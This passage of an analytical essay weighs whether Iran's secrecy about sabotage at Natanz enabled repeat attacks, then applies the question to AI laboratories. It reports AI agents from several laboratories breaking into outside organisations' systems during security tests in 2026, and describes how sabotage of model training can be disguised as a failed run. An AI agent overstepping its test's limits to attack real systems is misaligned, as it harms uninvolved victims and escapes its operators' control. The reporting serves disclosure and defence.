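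Another Iranian official has described a warning that may have gone to the wrong people. In November 2020, attackers used a remote-controlled weapon to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's most prominent nuclear scientist. The intelligence minister, Mahmoud Alavi, said afterwards that he had warned the security forces two months earlier about a plot at that exact place. He said the planner belonged to the armed forces, whose members his ministry had no power to investigate. If this is true, the warning may have reached the planner's colleagues, or even the planner. But Alavi was also defending his ministry after a serious failure.

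A victim in this position should be careful about what it tells the security service, but that isn't in itself a reason to withhold the findings from its engineers. A spy among the investigators can read the findings whether or not engineers at the next plant receive them, so withholding them hides them only from the defenders. The argument for silence is much stronger when the suspected spy is an engineer at one of the sites that would get the warning.

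A plant could bypass a penetrated service by warning another plant directly, but the sender would have to know that the service was penetrated. Sources in Tehran's Evin prison told the BBC that the prison had held scores of high-ranking Revolutionary Guards commanders in its ward for people accused of spying. The government doesn't publish their names, to protect the Guards' reputation, so an official who sent one of them a report might never learn that it had gone to a suspected spy. A direct warning is also dangerous for the sender. Iran executes nuclear staff for passing on information, so few engineers would want to explain why they had discussed an attack outside official channels.

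### Choices between silence and publication

Limited circulation means giving the facts of an attack only to a named group that needs them. Suppose each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing the warning to the attacker. With one reader at each of the nine sites, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent. With ten at each site it is 60 per cent, and with 125 readers in all it exceeds the 71 per cent limit. On these assumptions, a victim can safely tell a few engineers at every site but not the whole workforce.

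A small group may leave out the one person who would have recognised the problem. Nobody drawing up a list at Natanz in 2009 would have thought to include an antivirus firm in Belarus. The victim can reduce this risk by putting one person in charge of adding people to the group when new evidence suggests that others could help.

The victim can also share the attack method without giving its name, as CERT Polska did for the Polish wind and solar farms. This protects the victim from customers, rivals and superiors looking for someone to blame. It hides little from the saboteur, who usually knows whom he attacked. The balloons were unusual because Japan did not know where they had landed. Even after 22 May, censors asked the press not to identify landing sites without official approval. In June they let a Utah newspaper print an interview with a sheriff who had fought for 55 minutes to tie down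 a balloon, but he was not named. If a warning leaves out the victim's name, though, other sites can't ask the victim questions. And if only two plants use a certain controller, describing the controller nearly identifies the victim.

Delayed release protects an investigation or gives the sites time to make repairs before imitators learn of the flaw. The losses from delay depend on what the attacker does in the meantime. If he strikes one unwarned site each month, the victim loses an average of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of a facility for every month of delay. The victim can avoid much of this loss by warning the sites immediately and delaying only the public account. It should also set a date for reviewing the decision, because the reason for a delay can disappear without anyone noticing, as it did when Japan stopped launching balloons.

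Nuclear power companies have a permanent system for telling each other bad news. In 1989, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) began its first programme, to share information about events at plants. Members must report events that meet defined criteria, WANO's Peter Prozesky told EPRI Journal (2017), an American electricity research magazine. WANO analyses the reports and gives members the lessons, according to its *Peer Review*. It distributes its material through a secure website, according to the IAEA.

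For major events, WANO recommends preventive measures that members must carry out, and industry reviewers visit to check whether they have. This addresses the failure at the Soviet RBMK plants, which ignored the finding from Ignalina. Because the reports stay among members, operators can be more candid than they would be in public. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a plant has ignored a lesson, and Prozesky admitted that some "silent" units still report no events in a year.

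WANO's system was built for accidents, and sabotage may not fit it. The IAEA's guide *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* leaves out security events, mainly because some of the information may be confidential, though it says that much of its advice would apply to them. A plant that strictly separated security events from other events might tell other plants that a valve had failed but not that somebody had tampered with it. Engineers at those plants would then check their own valves for wear and find none.

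## Was Natanz hit repeatedly because Iran hid the attacks?

Iran's secrecy was probably not the reason Natanz was hit repeatedly, or at least not the main reason. Saboteurs damaged the site repeatedly over about fifteen years, and in 2020 and 2021 they exploited two weaknesses that Iran had encountered before. But Fereydoon Abbasi had described both weaknesses to an international conference in 2012, when he headed the AEOI. The April 2021 explosion seems to be the only attack that better-informed staff would have had a real chance of preventing, and outsiders can't tell how much the staff knew.

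If secrecy was the main reason Natanz was hit repeatedly, we would expect the attackers to have kept getting in through flaws that some Iranians knew about and others did not. We would also expect investigators to have had facts that the people who ran the plant and checked its deliveries lacked, and the flaws to have been repaired once they were disclosed.

### Two decades of attacks

The table lists the known attacks that damaged Natanz or its equipment, along with a failed attack on its power line.

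| Attack | Way in | What Iran said, and when | What earlier attacks could have taught | Old weakness reused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supplies, 2006 | Tampered parts from abroad | January 2007: someone had "manipulated" equipment | Nothing, as far as outsiders know | No |
| Stuxnet, about 2007 to 2010 | Code that a spy and unwitting engineers carried in | November 2010: software had affected a few centrifuges | To check the devices that power the motors | Partly: similar devices, but through software |
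| Pressure gauges, 2011 | Tiny explosives in parts from abroad | May 2012 to the IAEA, September 2012 in public | To open foreign equipment before installing it | Yes |
| Power line, probably 2011 | Bomb on a pylon outside the site | September 2012 | Little | No |
| Assembly hall, July 2020 | Explosives inside a heavy table | An "incident" that day, sabotage in August, the table by April 2021 | That foreign equipment can contain explosives | Yes, with a new hiding place |
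| Power system, April 2021 | Disputed | An "accident" that morning, "nuclear terrorism" soon after | That heavy equipment can hide a bomb, and that saboteurs attack the power supply | Yes |
| Air strikes, June 2025 | Bombing from the air | November 2025: enrichment had stopped because of the attacks | That losing power wrecks centrifuges | Yes, but openly |
| Air strikes, March 2026 | Bombing from the air | Announced a strike the same day | That aircraft can reach the site | Yes, but openly |

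Iran spoke about the earliest of these attacks fairly soon. In 2006 power supplies for its centrifuges blew up. The United States had diverted and tampered with them before delivery, according to The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*, also by Sanger. An explosion at Natanz, apparently the same one, destroyed 50 centrifuges. The Jerusalem Post's *US sabotaging Iran nukes* reports that in January 2007 Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of the AEOI, said someone had "manipulated" some of the equipment. After that, anyone at Natanz who followed the news had reason to distrust equipment deliveries.

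Learning that lesson would not have stopped Stuxnet. The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* points out that the worm attacked the plant's frequency converters, which are also power supplies. An inspector checking the converters for tampered hardware would have found nothing wrong, because the false commands came from elsewhere.

### Explosives in foreign equipment

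Abbasi has described explosives in centrifuge parts at least twice. In 2021 he said saboteurs had put explosives the size of lentils into the centrifuges' pressure gauges ten years earlier, Iran International reports. In 2012 he said staff had found a tiny explosive in a centrifuge's vacuum equipment. Iran had bought 200 such items abroad four years before, and the saboteurs had waited for staff to install them, according to Israel National News. He was probably talking about the same devices both times, since a centrifuge's gauges have to measure a near-vacuum.

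If so, Iran bought the gauges in about 2008, a year after Aghazadeh's public remark. It already knew that suppliers might deliver sabotaged goods, but it still bought and installed more of them.

Abbasi also disclosed the discovery to the IAEA. On 20 May 2012 he showed the agency's head a device with explosives inside, and that September he raised the matter at its annual conference, according to his *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi* (2012), even though he told the same audience that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. But he wanted to hide the damage, and complained that the IAEA's reports counted Iran's working centrifuges so exactly that saboteurs could tell how well their attacks had worked. In 2020 Iran instead admitted the damage within days but withheld the method.

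The AEOI then exhibited allegedly sabotaged equipment in 2012 and again in 2014, when Ali Akbar Salehi, once more head of the agency, opened the show. He claimed that European manufacturers had let an American laboratory tamper with their products. He also thanked the West for how much its sabotage had taught Iran's engineers, according to MEMRI's *Iranian Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2014). "We are suspicious of everything we purchase," he said, adding that staff needed to check everything at least once.

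Asghar Zarean, the AEOI's head of security, had been making similar claims all year. In March he said that Iran had stopped several sabotage attempts in a few months, including one at the Arak heavy-water reactor (AP, *Iran says sabotage prevented at nuclear facility*, 2014). He also said that scientists had caught tampered pumps before anyone used them, and that the contractor who sold them hadn't known they were tampered with (Gulf News, *Iran claims sabotage attempt at nuke plant*). In September he told visiting reporters that he wanted to raise awareness (AP, *Iran says it disrupts nuclear plots*, 2014).

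No independent source has confirmed these successes, and a security chief has a strong incentive to announce them. But the agency put booby-trapped equipment on show, so it was not hiding the general danger from its own engineers. This openness also helped the people trying to stop Iran's purchases. King's College London's *Sabotage?* (2014) explains that researchers studied the exhibits for clues to what Iran was buying illegally and how, and found gaps in the United Nations sanctions.

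By July 2020, the officials who checked deliveries at Natanz had been hearing for years that a foreign machine might contain a bomb. Abbasi accused them of negligence over the balancing table, but he also said an ordinary X-ray could not have found the explosives, according to MEMRI's *Top Iran Nuclear Official Fereydoon Abbasi* (2021). If he was right about the X-ray, the officials could have followed the rules and still let the table in. To stop it, they would have needed a better scanner or someone willing to reject any equipment they couldn't see inside.

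### Did the same trick work twice in nine months?

Accounts of the April 2021 attack differ on how the explosives got in. Abbasi said they were inside the cables from the backup batteries to the centrifuges. The Iran Primer notes that Alireza Zakani, head of parliament's research centre, said saboteurs had hidden 300 pounds of explosives in equipment Iran had sent abroad for repair. Officials later blamed Reza Karimi, who they said had brought the bomb to the power plant.

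In June 2021, an Israeli television interviewer gave another version while speaking to Yossi Cohen, who had just retired as head of the Mossad. The interviewer said that the man behind the explosions had supplied Iran with the marble foundation under the centrifuges. The Portland Press Herald's *Ex-Mossad chief signals that Israel attacked Iran nuclear assets* (2021) reports that Cohen did not directly claim the attacks, but said he would take the interviewer "to the cellar" at Natanz, where "the centrifuges used to spin".

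In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, an Iranian vice president and former foreign minister, seemed to support this. He said the AEOI had bought a centrifuge platform in which Israel had installed explosives. ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges* links his remark to the 2021 attack, but "platform" could just as easily mean the balancing table in the 2020 attack. In another translation, from Iran International's *Israel rigged centrifuge technology with explosives, Iran alleges* (2025), Zarif says staff detected the explosives. If so, he may have been describing a third bomb, which never went off.

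If the Israeli version is right, the saboteurs probably used the same method twice in nine months, hiding a bomb in a heavy object that the centrifuges needed. The timing also fits the argument against secrecy. On 6 September 2020 Iran's security bodies said they knew how the saboteurs had worked, but the AEOI did not publish the method. Abbasi described the table on television on 12 April 2021, a day after the next explosion.

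But a centrifuge's foundation has to be installed before the centrifuge. Salehi told Iranian media that the attack had damaged only IR-1s, the plant's oldest model, so any foundation beneath them may have been there for years. If so, stricter checks on deliveries after July 2020 would have missed it. Finding it would have required a search of the equipment already installed in the underground halls, and a good reason to disturb thousands of running machines.

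Finding one bomb can be that reason. Suppose that five of the 200 vacuum parts contained explosives. An inspector who opens 20 of them at random has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one bomb. If he finds one, he will open the other 180 parts. An inspector at another site with parts from the same batch will open all of his only if somebody tells him about the bomb. If investigators who found explosive residue in the remains of a table told nobody in the underground halls, they withheld this kind of warning.

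### Buying from smugglers

Because Iran relied on smugglers, its engineers could rarely consult the manufacturers, and saboteurs had more chances to tamper with parts on the way. Zarif blamed sanctions, which forced Iran to buy through several dealers instead of directly from a factory, and Israel had to infiltrate only one dealer.

Suppose each dealer has a 5 per cent chance of working for the other side, knowingly or not. A purchase through one dealer then carries a 5 per cent risk of tampering, and a purchase that passes through four carries a risk of about 19 per cent. Telling the staff at Natanz about earlier attacks doesn't change these risks and can only help them find tampered equipment after the dealers send it.

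This was a real route for sabotage. The New York Times reported that, according to Swiss court records, the CIA had recruited insiders in the Tinner family's business, part of the Pakistani network that sold nuclear equipment to Iran, and that they had supplied faulty goods. Stewart, Stricker and Albright (2014) describe a scheme to sell Iran pressure gauges that centrifuge plants can use, through the Chinese subsidiary of an American company, in *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran*. They don't suggest that anyone had tampered with these gauges. But Abbasi's lentil-sized explosives were in pressure gauges, so this trade would have suited a saboteur well.

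Sanctions are therefore a strong alternative explanation to secrecy. With open access to the market, Iran could have changed suppliers after 2006 and returned suspicious parts to the manufacturer. Sanctions made both difficult, regardless of what Iran told its staff.

### Cutting the electricity

A centrifuge needs electricity to stop safely as well as to run. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, told The Intercept that an IR-1 has to slow down in stages and settle at each one. If the power fails suddenly, the rotor begins to vibrate, scrapes against the casing a few millimetres away and can break apart. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, added that the resulting metal dust can get into the pipes and break other machines. The main supply can fail without doing harm if the backup starts, so an attacker has to disable both.

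Iran must have known about this weakness. In his 2012 speech, Abbasi called a power cut "one of the ways to break down centrifuge machines". He said explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow, Iran's other enrichment plant, on 17 August, and had also cut the lines to Natanz. He gave no date for the Natanz attack, but in 2021 he said "the enemy" had bombed a pylon near the plant in 2011 without bringing it down (Iran Times, 2021).

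If these were the same attack, the sequence is close to what the secrecy explanation predicts. Saboteurs attacked one plant's electricity supply, Iran apparently said nothing publicly, and about a year later they attacked a sister facility's supply. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says saboteurs cut power to nuclear site* reports that Iran does not seem to have mentioned even the Fordow attack until Abbasi's speech a month later.

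But Fordow apparently was not damaged. Abbasi said backup power had protected it. IAEA inspectors visited the day after the explosion, and the agency's report at the end of August mentioned no damage, though the inspectors may have missed some. The AEOI ran both plants, so the people responsible for Fordow could have heard about the pylon without any public announcement. Fordow may also have had backup power from the start, because every enrichment plant needs it.

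Iran then built a power plant inside the Natanz complex so the centrifuges would no longer depend on outside power lines, according to Iran Times. In April 2021 an explosion destroyed the independent internal power system that served the underground halls, according to intelligence officials cited in ASIS International's *Disruption at Iranian Atomic Site Called 'Nuclear Terrorism'* (2021). Abbasi said the explosion had damaged both the main distribution system and the cable from the backup batteries, and he called the plan brilliant. Iran had fixed the weakness the saboteurs tried to use in 2011, and they had found a harder way to do the same damage.

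In June 2025 Israeli air strikes destroyed the electricity infrastructure of the underground plant at Natanz, where about 13,500 centrifuges were running. The Indian Express' *Natanz attack* (2026) reports that the IAEA thought all of them had probably been severely damaged, if not destroyed. Abbasi had told the IAEA in 2012 that Iran's experts had found ways to keep nuclear facilities intact under air raids, but these evidently didn't protect the power supply.

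### What did the staff know?

After the April 2021 attack, Kamalvandi, the AEOI's spokesman, first reported an accident in the electricity grid, and officials said the centrifuges were undamaged. Within weeks officials were talking about replacing broken machines, and Zakani said the attack had damaged or destroyed several thousand. The early statements look like public denial, though part of the reason for them may be that officials didn't yet know about the damage. The Intercept explains that damage to a centrifuge is usually inside, where technicians can't see it until they take off the casing.

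The false story about the damage can't have fooled those technicians for long, but a false or missing account of how the explosives got in could have, because replacing broken rotors doesn't show how a bomb got into the building. Internal concealment would have mattered most on this point, and none of the published accounts includes what the technicians heard.

Abbasi counted five large explosions at Natanz in fifteen years. At most four are publicly known: the power supplies in 2006, the pylon, and the blasts of July 2020 and April 2021. Iran may have hidden a fifth, and Iran Times suggests that the Revolutionary Guards covered up earlier attacks. But Iran Times also suspects that he included Stuxnet, which was not an explosion. And since Abbasi knew about all five, a cover-up would show only that Iran hid an attack from the public.

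Iran's official statements are weak evidence. In 2012 Abbasi told the newspaper *Al Hayat* that Iran had given out false information about its nuclear programme because of foreign spying (*Iran claims to provide false information about nuclear program because of spies*, Physics Today, 2012). He did not say what was false or who had received it. Iran may therefore have lied about its failures, the plots it foiled, or both.

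Some of the country's most senior politicians sounded poorly informed themselves. After the 2021 explosion, Es'haq Jahangiri, the first vice president, asked which body was supposed to stop the country's enemies and whether anyone had ever been punished for failing. "Nobody is ready to be responsible," he said. Iran Times took this as an attack on the Guards, who protected the site, and Jahangiri surely knew the answer to his first question. His second question matters more, because if no official had ever been punished for failing to stop an attack, those responsible had little reason to make sure others learned from it.

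### Other reasons for the repeated attacks

Natanz was the centre of Iran's enrichment programme and could not be moved, so Iran's enemies would have kept trying to sabotage it whatever Iran told its engineers. The number of successful attacks means little without the number of attempts. Suppose the staff at a site learn enough to reduce each attempt's chance of success to 10 per cent, the figure used earlier for a site whose staff had acted on a warning. Twenty attempts would still produce two successful attacks on average, with an 88 per cent chance of at least one.

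There may well have been 20 attempts. Besides the foiled plots Zarean described in 2014, Iran reported computer viruses aimed at its nuclear programme in 2011 and 2012, and claimed to have stopped a "new generation of Stuxnet" in 2018. Outsiders usually see the explosions but have to take Iran's word for the failed attempts. If even half of its claims are true, Natanz's defences were better than a list of explosions suggests.

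The attackers also kept changing their methods, so what Iran learned from one attack was often little help against the next. They tampered with hardware in 2006 and then turned to software with Stuxnet. Later attacks involved tiny explosives, a pylon, a table and the internal power supply. Abbasi said they were patient enough to send faulty equipment for five or ten years and wait for Iran to use it.

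Ukraine's power grid is a useful comparison because Ukraine did not hide the attacks on it. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers, and foreign and Ukrainian specialists published detailed analyses within months. A year later hackers blacked out part of Kyiv with new malware. Openness did not stop a capable attacker from returning to the same kind of target, though we can't tell from these two attacks how many others it prevented.

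Insiders got around some of Iran's defences. A mole working for Dutch intelligence carried the first version of Stuxnet into Natanz on a USB stick, according to The Intercept, and Zero Day's *Going Nuclear* dates that version to 2007. Iran said Karimi, its suspect in the 2021 attack, had fled the country before the bomb exploded. It did not explain how he had got into the site, and a month later he was still not on Interpol's public list of wanted people. If he did plant the bomb, a full briefing on the July 2020 attack would have helped his colleagues look for the bomb, but would also have told him what they were looking for.

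Abbasi blamed routine, saying that the security forces learned from every attack but that daily repetition wore down their attention. The dates fit this quite well, since most of the publicly known attacks came in two waves, one that ended in 2012 and another that began in 2018. In 2014 Salehi was telling engineers to check everything. If officials had inspected 50 deliveries a week from then on, they would have cleared about 15,000 harmless ones by the summer of 2020, and almost anyone would have stopped expecting a bomb.

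Staff might leave the table unchecked out of routine or because secrecy kept anyone from telling them to check it, and the two can look the same from outside. Abbasi's charge of negligence implies that someone had told them, but he also admitted that he didn't know whether the staff had X-rayed the table.

### Did repairs follow disclosure?

Iran did make repairs, but their timing doesn't clearly favour the secrecy explanation. It built the on-site power plant some time after the 2011 attack on the pylon, and no published account records whether work began before or after Abbasi's speech in September 2012. The AEOI already knew that someone had bombed its power line, so it could have ordered the plant with or without a public announcement.

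In the same speech Abbasi said that Iran had increased the number of centrifuges by half, partly to cope with possible damage. Spare capacity is a sensible defence when operators expect more sabotage, because it works even if nobody understands the next attack. It helped again after the damage in April 2021. Janes noted that intelligence officials had said repairs could take up to nine months, and that Salehi played this down. By mid-November IAEA inspectors found that 28 of the 31 IR-1 cascades at Natanz were enriching uranium again.

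Iran's most visible change is the move underground. On 10 April 2021, Salehi said on state television that Iran had responded to the previous summer's explosion by building a new site inside a mountain near Natanz. He said it was also moving its other sensitive facilities into the mountains, according to Iran International's *Iran's Top Nuclear Official Says Attack On Natanz Is A 'Despicable' Act*. The next day, saboteurs wrecked centrifuges that were already underground.

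Building a factory inside a mountain protects it from aircraft and makes it harder to photograph, but doesn't stop someone from delivering a table with a bomb inside. If Salehi's main response to the table bomb was to dig, Iran had learned only what it already knew, that its enemies could destroy a building, and may have neglected to secure its deliveries. But outsiders wouldn't see stricter delivery checks, so the tunnels don't show that Iran failed to introduce them.

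The digging did make sense against air strikes. By February 2026 Iran had nearly finished a facility at Pickaxe Mountain, south of Natanz, that was reportedly 80 to 100 metres under granite and had not been hit in the June 2025 strikes.

The clearest case of repairs following disclosure came after an attack on an ally. In September 2024, thousands of pagers and radios used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, exploded. The Revolutionary Guards stopped using their own communication devices and inspected them, according to Iran International. They could react quickly because everybody had seen the attack and knew roughly how it worked. When a bomb goes off inside a closed nuclear plant, people elsewhere get no such warning unless those at the plant tell them.

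### How far secrecy explains each attack

Secrecy does not explain the air strikes of June 2025 and March 2026. The attackers came openly and did not need a weakness that Iran had failed to report to its own staff. Satellite images taken on 28 February 2026 showed that Iran had moved roadblocks away from the plant's vehicle entrance. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security thought this had probably prompted the strikes on the entrances a few days later, so better camouflage might have helped Iran more than keeping its staff better informed.

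Concealment does not explain the 2006 attack, unless Iran was already hiding an earlier one. Hiding the tampering with power supplies probably did not let Stuxnet in either, because a worm in the controllers had little in common with it. Concealment could have made Stuxnet last longer if officials recognised the worm in 2009 and kept quiet, but that is unproven.

Secrecy is unlikely to explain the explosives in the gauges, because the head of the AEOI had publicly complained of tampered equipment before Iran bought the gauges. It better explains the attack on the power line at Fordow, which followed a similar attack at Natanz that Iran had apparently not made public, but backup power seems to have prevented any damage at Fordow.

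Secrecy is also an unlikely explanation for the explosion of July 2020. Iran had publicized the danger of booby-trapped equipment for eight years, and Abbasi's account points to weak scanners and careless inspectors. An incident that is still secret could change this judgement. The case for secrecy would be much stronger if, for example, staff had found another bomb in heavy equipment before 2020 and told nobody at Natanz.

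April 2021 is different because secrecy is a possible cause. Iran's security bodies said they understood the July attack by early September, which left seven months to warn the staff in the underground halls. If they gave no warning and the bomb came in the same way, their silence may have led to the loss of several thousand centrifuges. If they did warn the staff, the staff may have searched badly, or the saboteurs may have hidden the bomb in the cables, which nobody had reason to open. An order from the autumn of 2020 to search the heavy equipment already in the halls would largely clear the security bodies. Testimony from the technicians that they first heard about the table from Abbasi's interview would be strong evidence that the security bodies failed to warn them.

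## What would AI laboratories lose by keeping sabotage to themselves?

Governments may come to see foreign AI laboratories much as Israel and the United States saw Natanz. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power will let a rival build an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Such a system would threaten other countries whether its makers controlled it or lost control of it. The threatened state would start by spying on the project. It might then use hackers or insiders to spoil the training quietly so that the finished model performs poorly, a tactic they compare to Stuxnet. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, or bomb the data centre itself. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

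Sabotage deters poorly when it is secret, because a government that thinks its laboratory had bad luck will pay for another attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues want every side to know that the others are ready to attack, so that nobody misreads an attack. A laboratory could also blame a foreign power for an ordinary bug and persuade its government to retaliate for an attack that never happened.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether a standoff based on the threat of sabotage would last, because laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but not governments. By that logic, laboratories that warned each other about sabotage would weaken the deterrent, but a company has little reason to stay vulnerable to preserve it, and the saboteur may be one of its own employees.

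### Sabotage that looks like a failed training run

To train a large AI model, a laboratory adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. This takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Chips fail, data contain errors, programmers make mistakes and some promising ideas don't work. Even without a fault, the result is hard to predict, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this helps saboteurs hide. Sabotage at Natanz left broken rotors as evidence that something was wrong, but a sabotaged model may still work, only less well than its makers hoped, and nobody knows how good it should have been.

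Innocent faults can also take weeks to clear up. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes problems in the servers that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. One problem sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September but needed two more weeks to roll it out everywhere. Another, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, caused errors as the model produced text. Customers using these models could complain about bad answers, but a model still in training has no customers to notice its faults.

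Suppose a laboratory scores each new model on a test, and unsabotaged runs vary around the expected score with a standard deviation of 2 points. A saboteur lowers every score by 2 points. About one unsabotaged run in six scores at least 2 points below expectation, so a single poor result doesn't prove sabotage. After four sabotaged runs, the average will typically be two standard errors below the expected score, which should make people suspicious. But a laboratory may attempt its largest run only once or twice a year, so it could lose years of work before it noticed. If the saboteur instead lowered the score of one run at each of four laboratories, the laboratories could see the pattern as soon as they pooled their scores, provided they all used the same test, but few companies would tell their rivals which of their models had disappointed them.

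Of the three costs of secrecy, this disguise most increases the loss of lessons, because nobody can learn from an attack that everyone mistakes for a disappointing result. The disguise also makes sabotage easy to conceal. Iran had to explain a burnt building, but a laboratory that knows of sabotage can restart the training run without a cover story. Its engineers may suffer too, since the obvious explanation for a mediocre model is that its designers made poor choices.

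A laboratory has one advantage over Natanz because it can keep the code, data and records from a run and repeat part of it, while a broken centrifuge rotor can't be restored. Repeating the run only helps if the saved copies haven't been tampered with and somebody is suspicious enough to pay for the computing time.

### ByteDance's intern

In the best-known case of sabotaged model training, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a training project. According to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, the company said so publicly only after speculation had spread on Chinese social media. It confirmed the dismissal on 19 October, about two months after it happened.

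ByteDance disputed how much damage the intern had done. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported the case under a headline that put the loss at $10 million. Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* notes that the company called reports of 8,000 disrupted chips inaccurate. In a statement that Futurism quotes, ByteDance said the interference had affected one team's research project, but not its commercial products or its large models. According to Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model*, however, the intern got into language-model infrastructure and delayed training. ByteDance had an obvious interest in understating the damage, and people who pass on rumours tend to exaggerate.

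Cybersecurity Help cites a report in Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet, that a machine-learning team at ByteDance had trouble finding the source of the disruption. The intern's colleagues apparently knew that something was wrong before they knew what it was, but it is unclear whether they suspected the code, the chips or each other. The case supports the claim that sabotage of training is hard to diagnose, but there is no good evidence that anyone at ByteDance made diagnosis harder by hiding what they knew.

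ByteDance directly informed the intern's university and industry associations, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. The warning went to a limited audience and was apparently about the intern. It would help an employer who was about to hire that person, but an employer whose own intern was doing the same thing would need to know the method.

A warning about a person also needs better evidence than a warning about a method. With the same numbers as the plant of 1,000 staff in the earlier example, a laboratory that passed on every name its first screen flagged would denounce about 50 innocent people to its whole industry.

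### What OpenAI told its staff in 2023

In 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's AI. This was theft, not sabotage, and the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but kept the breach from the public. The public learned of it about fifteen months later, when The New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024.

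OpenAI's staff knew about the breach even though the public didn't, so Business Insider was wrong to write that the company "never mentioned it to anyone". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, used what he knew about it when he wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI dismissed him the following spring. The timing alone doesn't show that the memo was the reason, but he could not have written it if the executives had kept the breach to themselves.

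The executives' reasons for telling no one else were weaker. According to Jackson, they saw no need to inform the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They reportedly didn't call the FBI because they thought the hacker had no link to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI is much better at checking for such a link than a software company.

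OpenAI later told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the underlying problem, but the fix protected only OpenAI. If the flaw was in software that other laboratories used, they stayed exposed as long as nobody told them. If it was specific to OpenAI's forum, they missed little more than a reminder to check their own forums. A theft like this can still help prepare for sabotage, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe spies going first to find out what saboteurs should attack.

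### How the news travelled in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 left a much fuller record of who told whom. During security tests, laboratories' own models broke into outside organisations' systems. Nobody was sabotaging the laboratories, but each laboratory discovered something embarrassing that its rivals needed to know.

Over a weekend in mid-July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models responsible were its own and that it had been testing them.

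Anthropic, which Nolan (2026) calls OpenAI's "bitter rival", responded by searching the records of its own tests. It started on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). On 27 July it notified the victims and Irregular, the company that had provided the test environment. Irregular reviewed its own records and told OpenAI about another incident on 29 July, according to a second statement from OpenAI (2026).

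Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, according to its spokesperson in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Meta publicly confirmed the incident after a story in The Information, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Google confirmed three break-ins by its Gemini model only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

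The table gives the dates. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents during tests at Irregular in May, though Anthropic says its earliest incident was in April.

| Whose models | When it happened | When the laboratory found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July | By 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
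| Anthropic | From April | 23 to 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's test | Apparently May | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Apparently May | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

The earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, but OpenAI's statement of 21 July led to discoveries at all four laboratories within about eight days. This is good evidence that one laboratory's admission can help its rivals find their own problems. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other laboratories to search their records too. It also listed several reasons why its own incidents were "quite different" from OpenAI's, so there was still some rivalry.

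When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an openly available model on its own machines instead, and it advised other companies to set one up in advance.

### Would an earlier warning have helped?

Irregular apparently could not have warned anyone before 23 July, because Anthropic says that neither company knew about the mistake in the test's set-up. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed went wrong, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, there would be a 19 per cent chance that 5,000 runs at one laboratory included at least one case. With four laboratories and 5,000 runs at each, the chance would be 57 per cent.

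Irregular could compare several laboratories' tests, much as SektorCERT could compare traffic across Danish energy companies. Irregular was therefore better placed than any customer to see the pattern, but saw it only after a customer had told it where to look.

Other laboratories might have started searching their records two months earlier if OpenAI had promptly disclosed its agents' attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The agents attacked on 11 May, and by the next day the RubyGems team was fighting the attack but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed its role on 11 September, after outside researchers had published their evidence, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. In July, OpenAI took about ten days to identify its own models and say so. If it had done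 the same in May, it could have alerted other laboratories before the end of the month, and some of the later break-ins, perhaps including the one at Hugging Face, might not have happened.

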